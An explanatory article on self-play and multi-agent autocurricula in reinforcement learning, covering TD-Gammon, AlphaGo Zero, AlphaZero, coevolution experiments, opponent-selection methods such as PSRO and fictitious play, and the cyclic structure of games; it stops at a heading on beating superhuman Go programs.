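# Multi-agent autocurricula and self-play as sources of unanticipated capability

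## Reinforcement learning and self-play: the background

Self-play trains a computer program against or alongside current or past copies of itself. Researchers have used it since the early checkers programs, and it produced the systems that overtook the strongest human players at Go. It is the simplest case of a broader process in which several learners share an environment and each one's progress changes the problem the others face, so the group produces its own sequence of training tasks. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, named such a sequence an autocurriculum. Training of this kind has long produced skills that the people running it did not build in and sometimes did not expect. Researchers now train language models by related methods, so the old question of how much of the outcome anyone could have foreseen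 now has practical importance.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a score. It receives an observation, such as a board position or a camera image, chooses an action, and gets back a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Today the policy is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. The sum of the rewards over a whole game or episode is called the return. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) formally defines the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected return.

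Rewards often come late. A Go program may get no reward for two hundred moves and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and it is hard to tell which moves led to the result. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, listed this "temporal credit assignment" problem among the reasons reinforcement learning had seen so few practical successes until then.

Policy gradient methods handle the problem by repetition. The agent plays many games, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts the network so that actions followed by a high return become more probable and actions followed by a low return become less probable. The tutorial *Vanilla Policy Gradient* presents this as the central idea of the method. A good move in a lost game may become less probable, but over enough games such errors average out. Most versions also compare each result with the return the agent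 could expect from that situation. Wolfe, in *REINFORCE*, gives the usual formula, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the expected return from situation s, Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in that situation, and A is the "advantage" of the action. Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage.

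Subtracting the expected return from the actual return explains why an agent eventually stops learning from a fixed task. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the agent succeeds with probability p. Its expected return is p, so a success is 1 − p above expectation and a failure is p below it. The average squared difference from expectation is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, about 0.01 at 99% success, and zero at 100%, when further successes no longer change the policy. The agent also learns nothing from a task at which it never succeeds, because p(1 − p) is again zero.

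Leibo and colleagues make the same point with a solitaire version of Go. One player places black stones on a 19 × 19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and after finding it the player has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent with white stones turns this trivial puzzle into Go.

The traditional remedy is a curriculum, a sequence of tasks chosen to direct learning, normally from easy to hard. But somebody has to build and rank the tasks, and Plaat (2026) notes in *Learning to Play* that curricula long saw little use in machine learning because researchers seldom had examples they could sort by difficulty. Self-play provides the ordering automatically. A beginner plays another beginner, and the opponent improves as fast as the learner, so the chance of winning, p, stays near one half, where p(1 − p) is largest.

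### Zero-sum games and equilibria

Most of the early successes of self-play came in zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. A penalty kick in football, simplified to two directions, is one example. The numbers are the kicker's payoffs, and the goalkeeper's are the same with the sign reversed.

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| **Kicker shoots left** | −1 | +1 |
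| **Kicker shoots right** | +1 | −1 |

A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given strategy of the opponent. If the kicker shoots left 60% of the time, the keeper's best response is to dive left every time, and the kicker then averages 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (+1) = −0.2 per kick. But a kicker who notices will switch to shooting right, the keeper will follow, and the two can chase each other round the table indefinitely. (Self-play can go in circles in the same way, and much of its craft lies in choosing opponents that prevent it.)

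The chase ends only if both players pick left and right at random with equal probability. Neither can then gain by changing strategy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least a certain average result whatever the opponent does, and in this game that result is zero. Chess and Go also have equilibria, but the games are far too large for anyone to compute them. Leibo and colleagues expect competing learners to approach equilibrium in games with few strategies, but they argue that self-play does seem able to keep generating new strategies in games the size of Go.

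### TD-Gammon, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built in the early 1990s, was a neural network that estimated the expected outcome of a backgammon position. During training it played both sides, always choosing the move with the best estimate. After each move, the learning rule adjusted the previous estimate towards the new one, and at the end of the game it adjusted the last estimate towards the actual result. The network began with random weights and played so badly at first that games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal human game. Within a few thousand games it had learned elementary tactics, such as hitting exposed pieces and playing safe, and after tens of thousands it had learned subtler ideas.

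The best of Tesauro's self-taught TD-Gammon networks started with no backgammon knowledge beyond the raw board. After 200,000 games, it played about as well as Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used hand-designed features. Adding those features to the self-taught network made it much stronger than any earlier program. TD-Gammon 2.1 lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

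TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For about thirty years, experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 with a bold move called slotting. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured splitting the two back pieces instead. A few top players tried this, and slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments by the time Tesauro wrote about it. The tournament results of the players who switched are better evidence for splitting than TD-Gammon's analysis, which is slightly circular on its own because it relied on thousands of games the program played against itself.

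Tesauro was cautious about extending the method to games without dice. Dice push the players into a wide variety of positions. Without them, a program could settle into a narrow set of positions and develop a terrible strategy that still looks good when it plays itself. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go. Tesauro guessed that such games would need some outside source of randomness.

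In 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. It had first learned from human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a training loop with two parts. A network takes the board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure then uses the network to look ahead along 1,600 simulated lines of play, and usually finds much stronger moves than those the network alone rates highest. The network is trained to match the search's moves and predict the eventual winner, with the result of the game as the only reward. The better network then makes the next round of search stronger.

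After three days of training and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Plaat attributes the speed of the training to the easy-to-hard ordering of self-play. That is plausible, but comparing AlphaGo Zero with the older AlphaGo, which took months to train, does not isolate the effect of ordering, because the network design also changed. Silver and colleagues found that two design changes each added about 600 Elo points, where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. In a cleaner test, they trained a network of the same design on human expert games. It predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it within 24 hours of starting training. This test does not isolate the effect of ordering either, because the games also came from a different source.

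After three hours of self-play training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. Over the following days it rediscovered joseki, the standard corner sequences developed by human players over centuries, and then abandoned some of them. At 10 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was a weak one. At 47 hours, it was one common among professionals, and the program later favoured a previously unknown variation. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things human players are taught, surprisingly late.

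AlphaZero applied nearly the same algorithm to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Its designers provided the randomness that Tesauro had thought necessary by adding noise to the search and choosing the early moves of each training game partly at random. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero trained for about nine hours on chess, then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion chess engine at the time. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

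Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, tracked the twelve most popular human chess openings through training and found that AlphaZero discovered all of them and played each one frequently. Some that it favoured midway through training had disappeared by the end, presumably because, as Leibo and colleagues suggest, the program had found them to be inferior. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes one such episode in detail. After both sides have advanced their king's pawns, the network quickly came to favour two second moves for White, a knight move and the advance of the queen's pawn. It then dropped the pawn move almost as quickly as it had adopted it.

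### Language models

Developers first pretrain a language model on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before. This gives it a great deal of knowledge and many human ways of writing and reasoning. Reinforcement learning comes later, often with verifiable rewards, which are computed by an automatic check such as running a program against tests or comparing an answer with the known solution. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the attempts that pass. In the earlier vocabulary, the observation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, so all its skill came from training, but a language model has already learned from much of what people have written, so it is often hard to tell whether reinforcement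 learning has taught it something or made an existing ability more reliable. A fixed list of problems also runs out, as solitaire Go does, which is one reason researchers became interested in self-play for these models.

### Three senses of "unanticipated"

People call the results of such training unanticipated, or emergent, and mean at least three different things by it.

In the weakest sense, a behaviour is emergent if nobody programmed it and the reward did not specify it. Every joseki (standard corner sequence) that AlphaGo Zero found qualifies, because its reward depended only on winning and losing. Nearly everything else a reinforcement learner does on the way to a distant goal also qualifies, and emergence in this sense is therefore common and not very surprising.

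A behaviour may also be one that the designers did not expect. Whether it is unexpected depends on the program, but just as much on who was asked and how hard they had thought about it. A Go player could have guessed that a strong program would rediscover human corner patterns, though the reward did not specify them. The team that built one such program was surprised that it learned ladders so late. Tesauro had not expected a network with no knowledge of backgammon to learn very much.

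The strongest claim is that nobody could have predicted the behaviour even in principle, because no analysis of the rules, the reward and the learning algorithm would have revealed it without running the training. Game-playing programs provide only weak evidence for this. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* compares four training runs that started from different random seeds. In the Ruy Lopez chess opening, two of the runs settled on a knight move as Black's reply, with a probability of around 90%. The other two gave that move less than 8% and preferred a one-square pawn move. AlphaZero reached similar strength in all the runs despite these different preferences. A chess expert could have named both replies beforehand, since theory rates them about equal, and anyone with the same seed, code and hardware could in theory repeat a run exactly. But the four runs do show that nobody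 could have forecast the particular reply from the rules and the algorithm alone.

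## How competition and cooperation create new tasks

In 2019, many researchers were training agents in elaborate simulated worlds, where they navigated mazes and foraged over rough ground. An agent stopped improving once it had learned what it could from its world. If intelligence is the ability to adapt to many complex environments, then making agents more intelligent requires more environments. People had to build each one by hand, which took about as much work as designing a video game. Leibo and colleagues (2019) call this bottleneck the "problem problem".

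In nature, new tasks arise without a designer. Early photosynthesising organisms filled the atmosphere with oxygen, and every species that later came to depend on it was adapting to conditions that other species had created. Leibo and colleagues propose that learning agents could supply one another with tasks in the same way. Their argument holds only if a change in one agent's strategy gives another agent something new to learn, and if competition or cooperation keeps the strategies changing.

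### Strategy and implementation

A strategic choice, in their terms, is a decision that matters to the other players, such as whether a predator chases its prey or ambushes it. An implementation policy is the sequence of elementary actions that carries it out. The penalty-kick table in the previous section left out implementation. A goalkeeper who decided to dive left simply did so, whereas a learning agent also has to learn how to dive, one movement at a time.

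The table below gives made-up payoffs for a predator against three prey strategies, assuming the predator is competent at both kinds of hunting.

| | Predator chases | Predator ambushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Prey stays in its burrow** | 0 | 0 |
| **Prey feeds alone in the open** | 1 | 3 |
| **Prey feeds in a herd with lookouts** | 2 | 0 |

While the prey stays underground, chasing and ambushing both earn the predator nothing, so training favours neither. When hunger drives the prey into the open, a predator that chases half the time and ambushes half the time expects a payoff of 2, which gives ambushing an advantage of +1 and chasing an advantage of −1. The predator has not changed, but ambushing is now the better strategy. The predator must learn to prefer it and also how to do it, which means choosing a spot, lying still and timing the leap. Once it can, the prey does better in a herd, and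 the predator's best response changes again.

Leibo and colleagues call each such change in the relative value of a policy a challenge, and an autocurriculum consists of these challenges. Challenges can also free a learner from a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. A predator that lives well enough by sprinting has little reason to learn stalking, which it will do badly at first. Once the prey becomes too fast to catch by sprinting, the predator has more reason to learn.

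Textbook reinforcement learning treats exploration and exploitation as a trade-off, in which an agent must sometimes give up reward to try actions it currently estimates to be worse. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) says that even where this trade-off can be avoided, somebody still has to decide what the agent should explore. With an adapting opponent, an agent that only pursues reward still ends up in unfamiliar situations, because the opponent keeps changing which behaviour is rewarded. The paper calls this "exploration by exploitation".

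Deliberate exploration is still necessary. A predator that has only ever chased will see its payoff rise from 0 to 1 when the prey comes out, but it has to try an ambush to learn that one would earn 3. Policy gradient methods normally leave some probability on each action, so the predator can try new behaviors, but a complicated ambush may be very unlikely to happen by chance.

### Rivals and free riders

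A challenge is exogenous when it comes from a rival at the same level, such as another agent, species or firm, and endogenous when it comes from conflict between the parts of a group. The same contest can be either, depending on where one draws the boundary of the group. Two boats fishing the same shoal are an exogenous challenge to each other, but their rivalry is an endogenous challenge for the village that owns both. Leibo and colleagues give cancer as a biological example of an endogenous challenge, in which cells multiply independently after escaping the controls that make them serve the body.

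Most endogenous challenges in the paper are social dilemmas, where what is best for each member is bad for the group. One example is the public goods game in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Suppose that seven players each receive 20 tokens a round and may put any of them into a common pool, which is multiplied by 1.6 and then shared equally. When one player contributes 20 tokens, each player gets about 4.6 back, so the contributor loses about 15.4. If all seven contribute everything, they finish with 32 tokens each, and if nobody contributes, they keep 20. But each player does better by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

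Fines can change this. In the same game, a player can spend one token to take three from another player. Spending six tokens on fines takes 18 from a free rider, more than the 15.4 gained by holding back. But an enforcer who spends all six tokens gets back only 4.6 when the offender contributes in the next round, and the five players who spent nothing also receive 4.6 each. These five are second-order free riders, because they benefit from enforcement without helping to fund it. The group could fine them too, but someone would have to spend tokens to do it.

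Leibo and colleagues conclude that social dilemmas have a "no-free lunch" property, meaning that a society that resolves one finds another elsewhere. For example, a society that hires watchmen then needs somebody to watch them. They think the resulting chain of institutions could form an autocurriculum that grows steadily in scope and complexity. They also consider several models that offer a way out. In some, punishment takes little effort, which they accept for cases such as farmland, where monitoring is easy, but not for the many shared resources that are hard to monitor. Others rely on reputation, which rewards people who find ways to inflate their own.

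The claim is probably too strong as a general rule. *When Punishment Pays* finds that in repeated games, over a wide range of the payoffs typical of economic experiments, punishing is in the punisher's own interest and creates no second-order dilemma. In the example above, if one set of fines keeps the offender contributing for two rounds, the enforcer gets back 9.1 tokens for the 6 spent. Everyone would still prefer someone else to pay, but a selfish player now has a reason to punish. Leibo and colleagues themselves list as open questions whether the property can be formalised and what experiments might refute it.

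Field evidence supports the first links of the chain better than the idea that it grows endlessly. The Turkana of Kenya rely on informal sanctions by their peers to sustain participation in dangerous warfare against other ethnic groups. Mathew (2017), in *How the Second-Order Free Rider Problem Is Solved in a Small-Scale Society*, presented Turkana subjects with hypothetical cases and found that they wanted to punish people who failed to sanction others or who sanctioned irresponsibly. They appear to do this with the same kind of disapproval they apply to everyone else, not with a new and more complex institution.

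### Arms races and the Red Queen

The competitive half of the argument comes from evolutionary biology. In *Arms races between and within species*, Dawkins and Krebs (1979) described how an adaptation in one lineage changes the selection pressure on another, whose counter-adaptation changes the pressure on the first. If this continues, the two can escalate as rival powers do in an arms race. One lineage may pull ahead if it is under stronger selection. Dawkins and Krebs illustrate this with the life-dinner principle, which holds that selection is stronger on prey than on predators because losing a chase kills the prey but only deprives the predator of a meal.

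Leigh Van Valen proposed a related idea, the Red Queen hypothesis, in 1973. As Solé (2022) recounts in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, Van Valen found in the fossil record that the members of most groups faced roughly the same risk of extinction however long they had existed. Later work found that modern mammal species are about as likely to die out as their ancestors of 200 million years ago. This is odd if adaptation makes species better at surviving. Van Valen explained that a species' competitors, predators and parasites adapt too, so it must keep changing just to hold its position, like Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who runs as fast as she can to stay where she is. Biologists still dispute how much of the pattern this explains. The rival "Court Jester" model gives more weight to unpredictable changes in the physical environment, especially over long periods.

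Self-play has the same ambiguity. An agent that wins half its games against its latest copy might be improving rapidly or not at all, since the score would be the same in either case.

Biologists also distinguish two patterns of constant change. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, a review of bacteria and the viruses that infect them, uses "arms race" only for cases in which each new mutation builds on earlier ones, so that the range of viruses a bacterium can resist keeps widening. In the other pattern, fluctuating selection, types can rise and fall in frequency without this build-up. Arms races tend to reach limits. *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites* notes that ever stronger attack and defence become harder to sustain and eventually meet physiological constraints. Dawkins and Krebs list several possible outcomes: one side may die out, one may reach an optimum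 that the other cannot disturb, both may settle into a local optimum, as flowers and bees may have done, or the race may cycle forever.

### Hillis's sorting networks

An early computer experiment applied coevolution to a practical problem, the design of sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the items at two positions in a sequence and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Designers want as few steps as possible. For sequences of 16 items, the best human design needed 65 steps in 1962 and 60 by the end of 1969.

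Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, tried to match this with a population of 65,536 candidate networks. He started them all with the 32 opening steps common to most of the best human designs. His program scored each network on a sample of test sequences, discarded the worse half, and bred the survivors with occasional mutations. The best result had 65 steps. Hillis gave two reasons for the lack of progress. The population got stuck on decent solutions that it could improve only by first making them worse, and after a few generations almost every network passed almost every test, so the scores hardly distinguished between them.

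He then let the tests evolve. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test sequences, and it scored a point for every sequence that a neighbouring network failed to sort. If many networks shared a flaw, parasites that exposed it multiplied, and the flawed design lost its advantage. Populations facing fixed tests tended to stall within a few hundred generations, whereas those facing evolving tests kept changing after tens of thousands. The best network had 61 steps, one more than the best human design.

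The experiment supports the claim that an adapting opponent can keep a learner from settling on a solution too early. It does not establish how much of the gain came from adaptation, because Hillis did not report the results of runs in which the tests varied without evolving. The parasites also reduced the computation each generation needed, which allowed longer runs. The task itself never changed, since every network was evolved to sort 16 items.

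*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) isolated the effect of adaptation much better, using Avida, a system of self-copying computer programs. Host programs obtain resources by computing logic functions, and a parasite can infect a host if the two compute at least one function in common. The hardest function evolved in 17 of 50 host populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them, although hosts received no extra reward for harder functions. In other runs, the researchers replayed recorded parasite populations, which changed over time but did not respond to the current hosts. These hosts evolved more complex functions than hosts without parasites, but less complex ones than hosts whose parasites could respond.

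A hand-built curriculum had done at least as well in an earlier Avida experiment without parasites. Researchers rewarded the simpler functions as stepping stones, and 23 of 50 populations evolved the hardest function. The parasites' contribution was that researchers no longer had to choose the stepping stones.

### Whether the challenges build on one another

None of this guarantees that later challenges will be harder than earlier ones. In the hunting table, the predator learns to ambush, the prey forms herds, and the predator's best response is to chase again. If it has forgotten how to chase, it will have to relearn something it once knew. Leibo and colleagues ask whether autocurricula will generate enough variety to solve the problem problem, and answer "Perhaps not", because the same lessons may recur.

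*Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) describes a continuing cycle of adaptation in a simulated contest between attackers and defenders. When the attackers learned to flank, the defenders learned to spread out. This favoured a tandem attack, which led the defenders to concentrate again. The paper treats this constant adaptation as desirable because it keeps agents from settling on one brittle policy, and when one side stopped adapting, the other soon stalled. But agents can adapt constantly while only relearning the same few counters.

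Leibo and colleagues propose cultural memory as the remedy. They observe that other animals also have autocurricula but have not built up technology as humans have. Humans differ in that they preserve inventions for a very long time and copy them accurately. Competition in a growing population prompts an invention, imitation spreads it, and the invention supports a larger population, which is less likely to lose a skill when one master craftsman dies. But Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, who include Leibo, point out that when inventing takes a lot of effort, imitators can outcompete inventors until there is little new left to imitate. They judged in 2024 that multi-agent algorithms still failed to produce inventions that build on one another indefinitely, and that arms races alone would probably not be enough.

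The Avida experiment supports the emphasis on memory. Parasites typically kept four or five functions and could still infect hosts of earlier types. This stopped hosts from alternating forever between two easy functions, which would otherwise have been possible because no function in Avida protects a host against all simpler parasites. Zaman and colleagues then removed the parasites' memory by keeping only one host or parasite mutant at each step. Hosts still faced a succession of new parasites, but they became no more complex than hosts that had never encountered a parasite.

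Memory of past opponents also reduced cycling in *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model evolved programs for Core War, a game where programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. Programs evolved against a single human-written opponent beat or tied with only 28% of human-written programs on average. When each new program instead had to beat earlier champions, performance against unfamiliar human-written programs rose over successive rounds. Keeping up to ten earlier champions as opponents, instead of one, cut rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%.

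As play improved, behaviour changed less with each round, partly because each new champion made up a smaller share of the opposition. Across 96 separate runs, behaviour also drifted weakly towards the same general-purpose way of playing, although the code remained different.

In both experiments, the opponents held the memory that mattered most. Most Avida hosts computed only one function at a time and had lost their old ones. Opponents with this kind of memory stop a learner from reusing an old trick, but cultural memory also preserves the learner's own inventions so that later ones can build on them.

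## Choosing opponents so that self-play does not go in circles

In the Core War experiment, programs went in circles less often when each new one had to beat several earlier champions. Anyone who trains agents by self-play must also choose which opponents they face. Researchers have worked out much of the theory for two-player games.

### The basic loop

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, write plain self-play as a short algorithm:

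1. Start with any agent and call it v₁.
2. Train an agent v₂ that beats v₁.
3. Train v₃ to beat v₂, v₄ to beat v₃, and so on.
4. After a chosen number of rounds, keep the latest agent.

The loop compares each agent only with its immediate predecessor, so it relies on the assumption that an agent that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier agents. This is false in rock-paper-scissors. Starting from rock, the loop produces paper, then scissors, then rock again. Leibo and colleagues describe this as an autocurriculum that "endlessly chases its own tail". Each agent always beats the previous one, so a record of the training would look like unbroken success, but after 300 rounds the loop is back at rock, which loses to the paper from the first round.

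Forgetting can cause the same problem in games that are less circular than rock-paper-scissors. For example, a predator may forget how to chase once it has learned to ambush.

### Playing against the past

The simplest remedy is to draw some opponents from earlier in training. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues tried this in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), using simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" in contests such as sumo wrestling. In one game, two ants raced to goals on opposite sides of an arena. When each trained against the other's latest version, one gained an advantage early in training and the other never caught up. Training against randomly chosen old versions was more stable.

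To find out how old the past opponents used in self-play should be, researchers trained simulated sumo wrestlers against four different ranges of past opponents and then had the wrestlers fight one another. Some of these matches were draws.

| Training opponents drawn from | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
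| Latest fifth of training | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Latest half of training | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole of training | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training against only the latest version of the opponent gave the fewest wins for both the ant and the humanoid, but the best range of versions to train against differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this is because an untrained humanoid cannot stand up and loses within a few steps, so a learner gets nothing from beating it, while an untrained ant on a small arena is still an obstacle.

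The agents also became too specialised in beating their own training partner and did poorly against opponents from a run with a different random seed. Training three policies together, with opponents drawn from the whole pool, produced a much better humanoid wrestler than training them separately, but made little difference for the ants.

OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained to play the team video game Dota 2, also practised against past versions of itself. Human players still found ways to exploit it, according to *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020).

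Fictitious play, a mathematical version of the idea, dates from 1951. A learner finds the best response to the whole record of past strategies, weighted by how often each has occurred. Suppose a learner plays rock-paper-scissors against its own record, starting with rock and moving on to the next strategy whenever two are equally good. It plays rock once, paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times, paper three times, and so on. The choices keep cycling, but the proportions in the record even out. After twelve rounds it contains four rocks, five papers and three scissors. An opponent who knew these proportions could win only a twelfth of a point per game on average, and after 300 rounds only a three-hundredth. The average amount a best-responding opponent could win against a strategy is called its exploitability. The useful product of fictitious play is therefore the mixture of everything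 in the record, since the latest strategy alone is as easy to beat as ever.

According to *Competing for pixels* (2024), reinforcement learning usually approximates this by picking past versions at random, as Bansal and colleagues did. Many of those games are wasted on opponents far too weak or too strong. Prioritised fictitious self-play instead chooses past versions based on how the learner performs against them, favouring the harder ones. The method is still in use, and *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it for keeping opponents varied.

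### Policy Space Response Oracles and the AlphaStar league

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that these methods are all versions of one procedure, which they called Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO). It keeps every policy trained so far and repeats four steps:

1. Play the policies against one another and record the average results in a table.
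2. Use the table to assign each policy a probability.
3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
4. Add the new policy to the collection.

The methods differ in the second step. Putting all the probability on the newest policy gives the basic loop, and spreading it evenly gives fictitious play. Treating the table as a small game and using its Nash equilibrium gives an older algorithm called double oracle.

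In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle might start with rock alone and add paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of the two-policy table is always to play paper, and the best response is scissors. Once the table contains all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. Nothing beats this mixture, so the procedure stops. By then it has found every strategy in the game, and in the worst case it must do the same in larger games. Filling in the table also takes more computation as players are added. With ten policies per player, it has 100 entries for two players and 100,000 for five.

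An equilibrium also assigns no probability to strategies that a sensible opponent would never use, so a policy trained only against it may do poorly against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy in the collection at least a small chance of being chosen as the opponent.

Balduzzi and colleagues also tried to make the collection more varied. In their version, each policy that the equilibrium uses trains only against the policies it already beats or ties with. In a continuous version of rock-paper-scissors, training each policy against the one it beats pushes the three further apart. Training each against the one that beats it would draw them towards the middle, because rock, for example, becomes more like scissors as it gets better against paper.

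They tested this on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players each divide ten coins among three areas and whoever puts more coins on an area wins it. The new method produced the strongest collection of policies. Double oracle and fictitious play performed about equally, and the final agent from plain self-play was worst. However, the collection of all the agents that self-play had produced along the way slightly outperformed the collections from double oracle and fictitious play. At least in Blotto, much of the weakness of plain self-play seems to come from discarding its old agents.

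DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a league of current and past agents. Some of the current agents, called "exploiters", were trained to find strategies that beat other agents in the league, so that the main agents would have to learn to counter them. The exploiters did not have to be good all-round players. Czarnecki and colleagues interpret this design as a deliberate attempt to cover the many playing styles of similar strength that counter one another.

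### Separating strength from cycles

Most games combine differences in overall skill with cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that the payoffs of any two-player zero-sum game in which both players have the same options can be split into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each strategy has a rating, and the result of a match is the difference between the two ratings. In the cyclic part, each strategy's wins and losses average out to zero.

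Suppose that strategy 1 beats strategies 2 and 3, and strategy 2 beats strategy 3, each time by 3 points. A strategy's rating is its average result against all three, including a draw with itself. The ratings are (0 + 3 + 3)/3 = 2 for strategy 1, (−3 + 0 + 3)/3 = 0 for strategy 2, and (−3 − 3 + 0)/3 = −2 for strategy 3. Subtracting the difference between two strategies' ratings from the result of their match leaves the cyclic part of that result.

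| Match | Actual result | Difference in ratings | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 2 against 3 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 1 against 3 | 3 | 4 | −1 |

In the remainder, 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each by one point, which is rock-paper-scissors.

Yet this game has no cycle. Strategy 1 beats both of the others, and self-play would find it and stay there. The cyclic part appears only because ratings have to add up, which makes the rating gap between 1 and 3 twice the gap between neighbours, even though the actual margin is the same in every match. A game can therefore have a cyclic part without containing a cycle. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) gives an example of a perfectly ordered game that splits into two parts, neither of which is ordered. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues against fixing the transitive part in advance as a single additive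 score, and proposes a different split.

If strategy 3 beat strategy 1 by 3 points instead, all the ratings would be zero, the remainder would account for the whole game, and plain self-play would never settle on one strategy.

### Spinning tops

How much trouble cycles cause depends on the skill level at which they occur. Czarnecki and colleagues propose that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The bottom is narrow because there are few ways to lose to everyone. The middle is wide because moderately good players have many styles, each with its own counters. Near the top, skill matters more than style, so the shape narrows again.

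There is a proof that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Each player could spend the opening placing stones on one half of the board in an order that encodes an identity number. Both could then consult a prearranged table that lists, for each pair of numbers, who should win and who should resign. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle of this length. No sensible person would play like this, and the proof does not show whether cycles become rarer among good players.

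The evidence for that comes from simulations. For several games, Czarnecki and colleagues ran standard search programs at many strengths with different random seeds, and added some that tried to lose, which gave them about 1,000 agents per game. For StarCraft II, they used agents from AlphaStar's training. The results for nine real games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, had roughly the predicted shape. The exception was Colonel Blotto, where better players had to mix more strategies.

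Czarnecki and colleagues then simulated learning with groups of different sizes. Each group started with the weakest strategies, and at every step the weakest strategy that could beat the group on average replaced the oldest member. Small groups went in circles. Above a critical size, nearly all groups in the real games reached the best strategies. No group was large enough to do so in the continuous version of rock-paper-scissors, while a single agent was enough in a game where results depend only on the players' ratings.

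The picture implies that a learner needs the widest range of opponents when it is mediocre and a narrower range as it improves. A system that starts out strong, because it imitates human experts or searches ahead, can skip much of the wide middle. This may help explain why AlphaZero, with its powerful search, succeeded with simple self-play. But nobody can measure the width of a large game without exploring all of it, so designers cannot use the theory to work out how many opponents to keep.

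### Where the guarantees hold

The firmest results are for two-player zero-sum games, where the average strategy in fictitious play approaches a Nash equilibrium and double oracle reaches one if it can find exact best responses. As in the penalty-kick game, no opponent can make an equilibrium strategy do worse on average than its equilibrium payoff, because whatever an opponent loses by a mistake, the other player wins.

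This argument fails when there is a third player. If B makes a mistake, C may get all the benefit and A may lose too, even if A plays an equilibrium strategy perfectly. Mixed motives cause a different problem, because a game may then have several incompatible equilibria. If everyone drives on the left, nobody gains by switching, and the same is true of the right, but a driver who learned on one side is dangerous in a country that uses the other. Lanctot and colleagues warn that policies trained against one computed equilibrium can overfit to it in the same way.

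Finding an equilibrium also becomes harder. For a two-player zero-sum payoff table, the time needed grows polynomially with the number of strategies. With more players or mixed motives, the problem is PPAD-complete, and researchers consider it intractable. Fully cooperative games, where all players receive the same payoff, are a partial exception because fictitious play still converges in them.

Even for two-player zero-sum games, the proofs describe procedures that nobody can carry out exactly in Go. Reinforcement learning finds a good response but not necessarily the best one, and any collection of trained agents is a tiny sample of the possible strategies. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that seems inferior to another in such a sample may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet.

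### Beating superhuman Go programs

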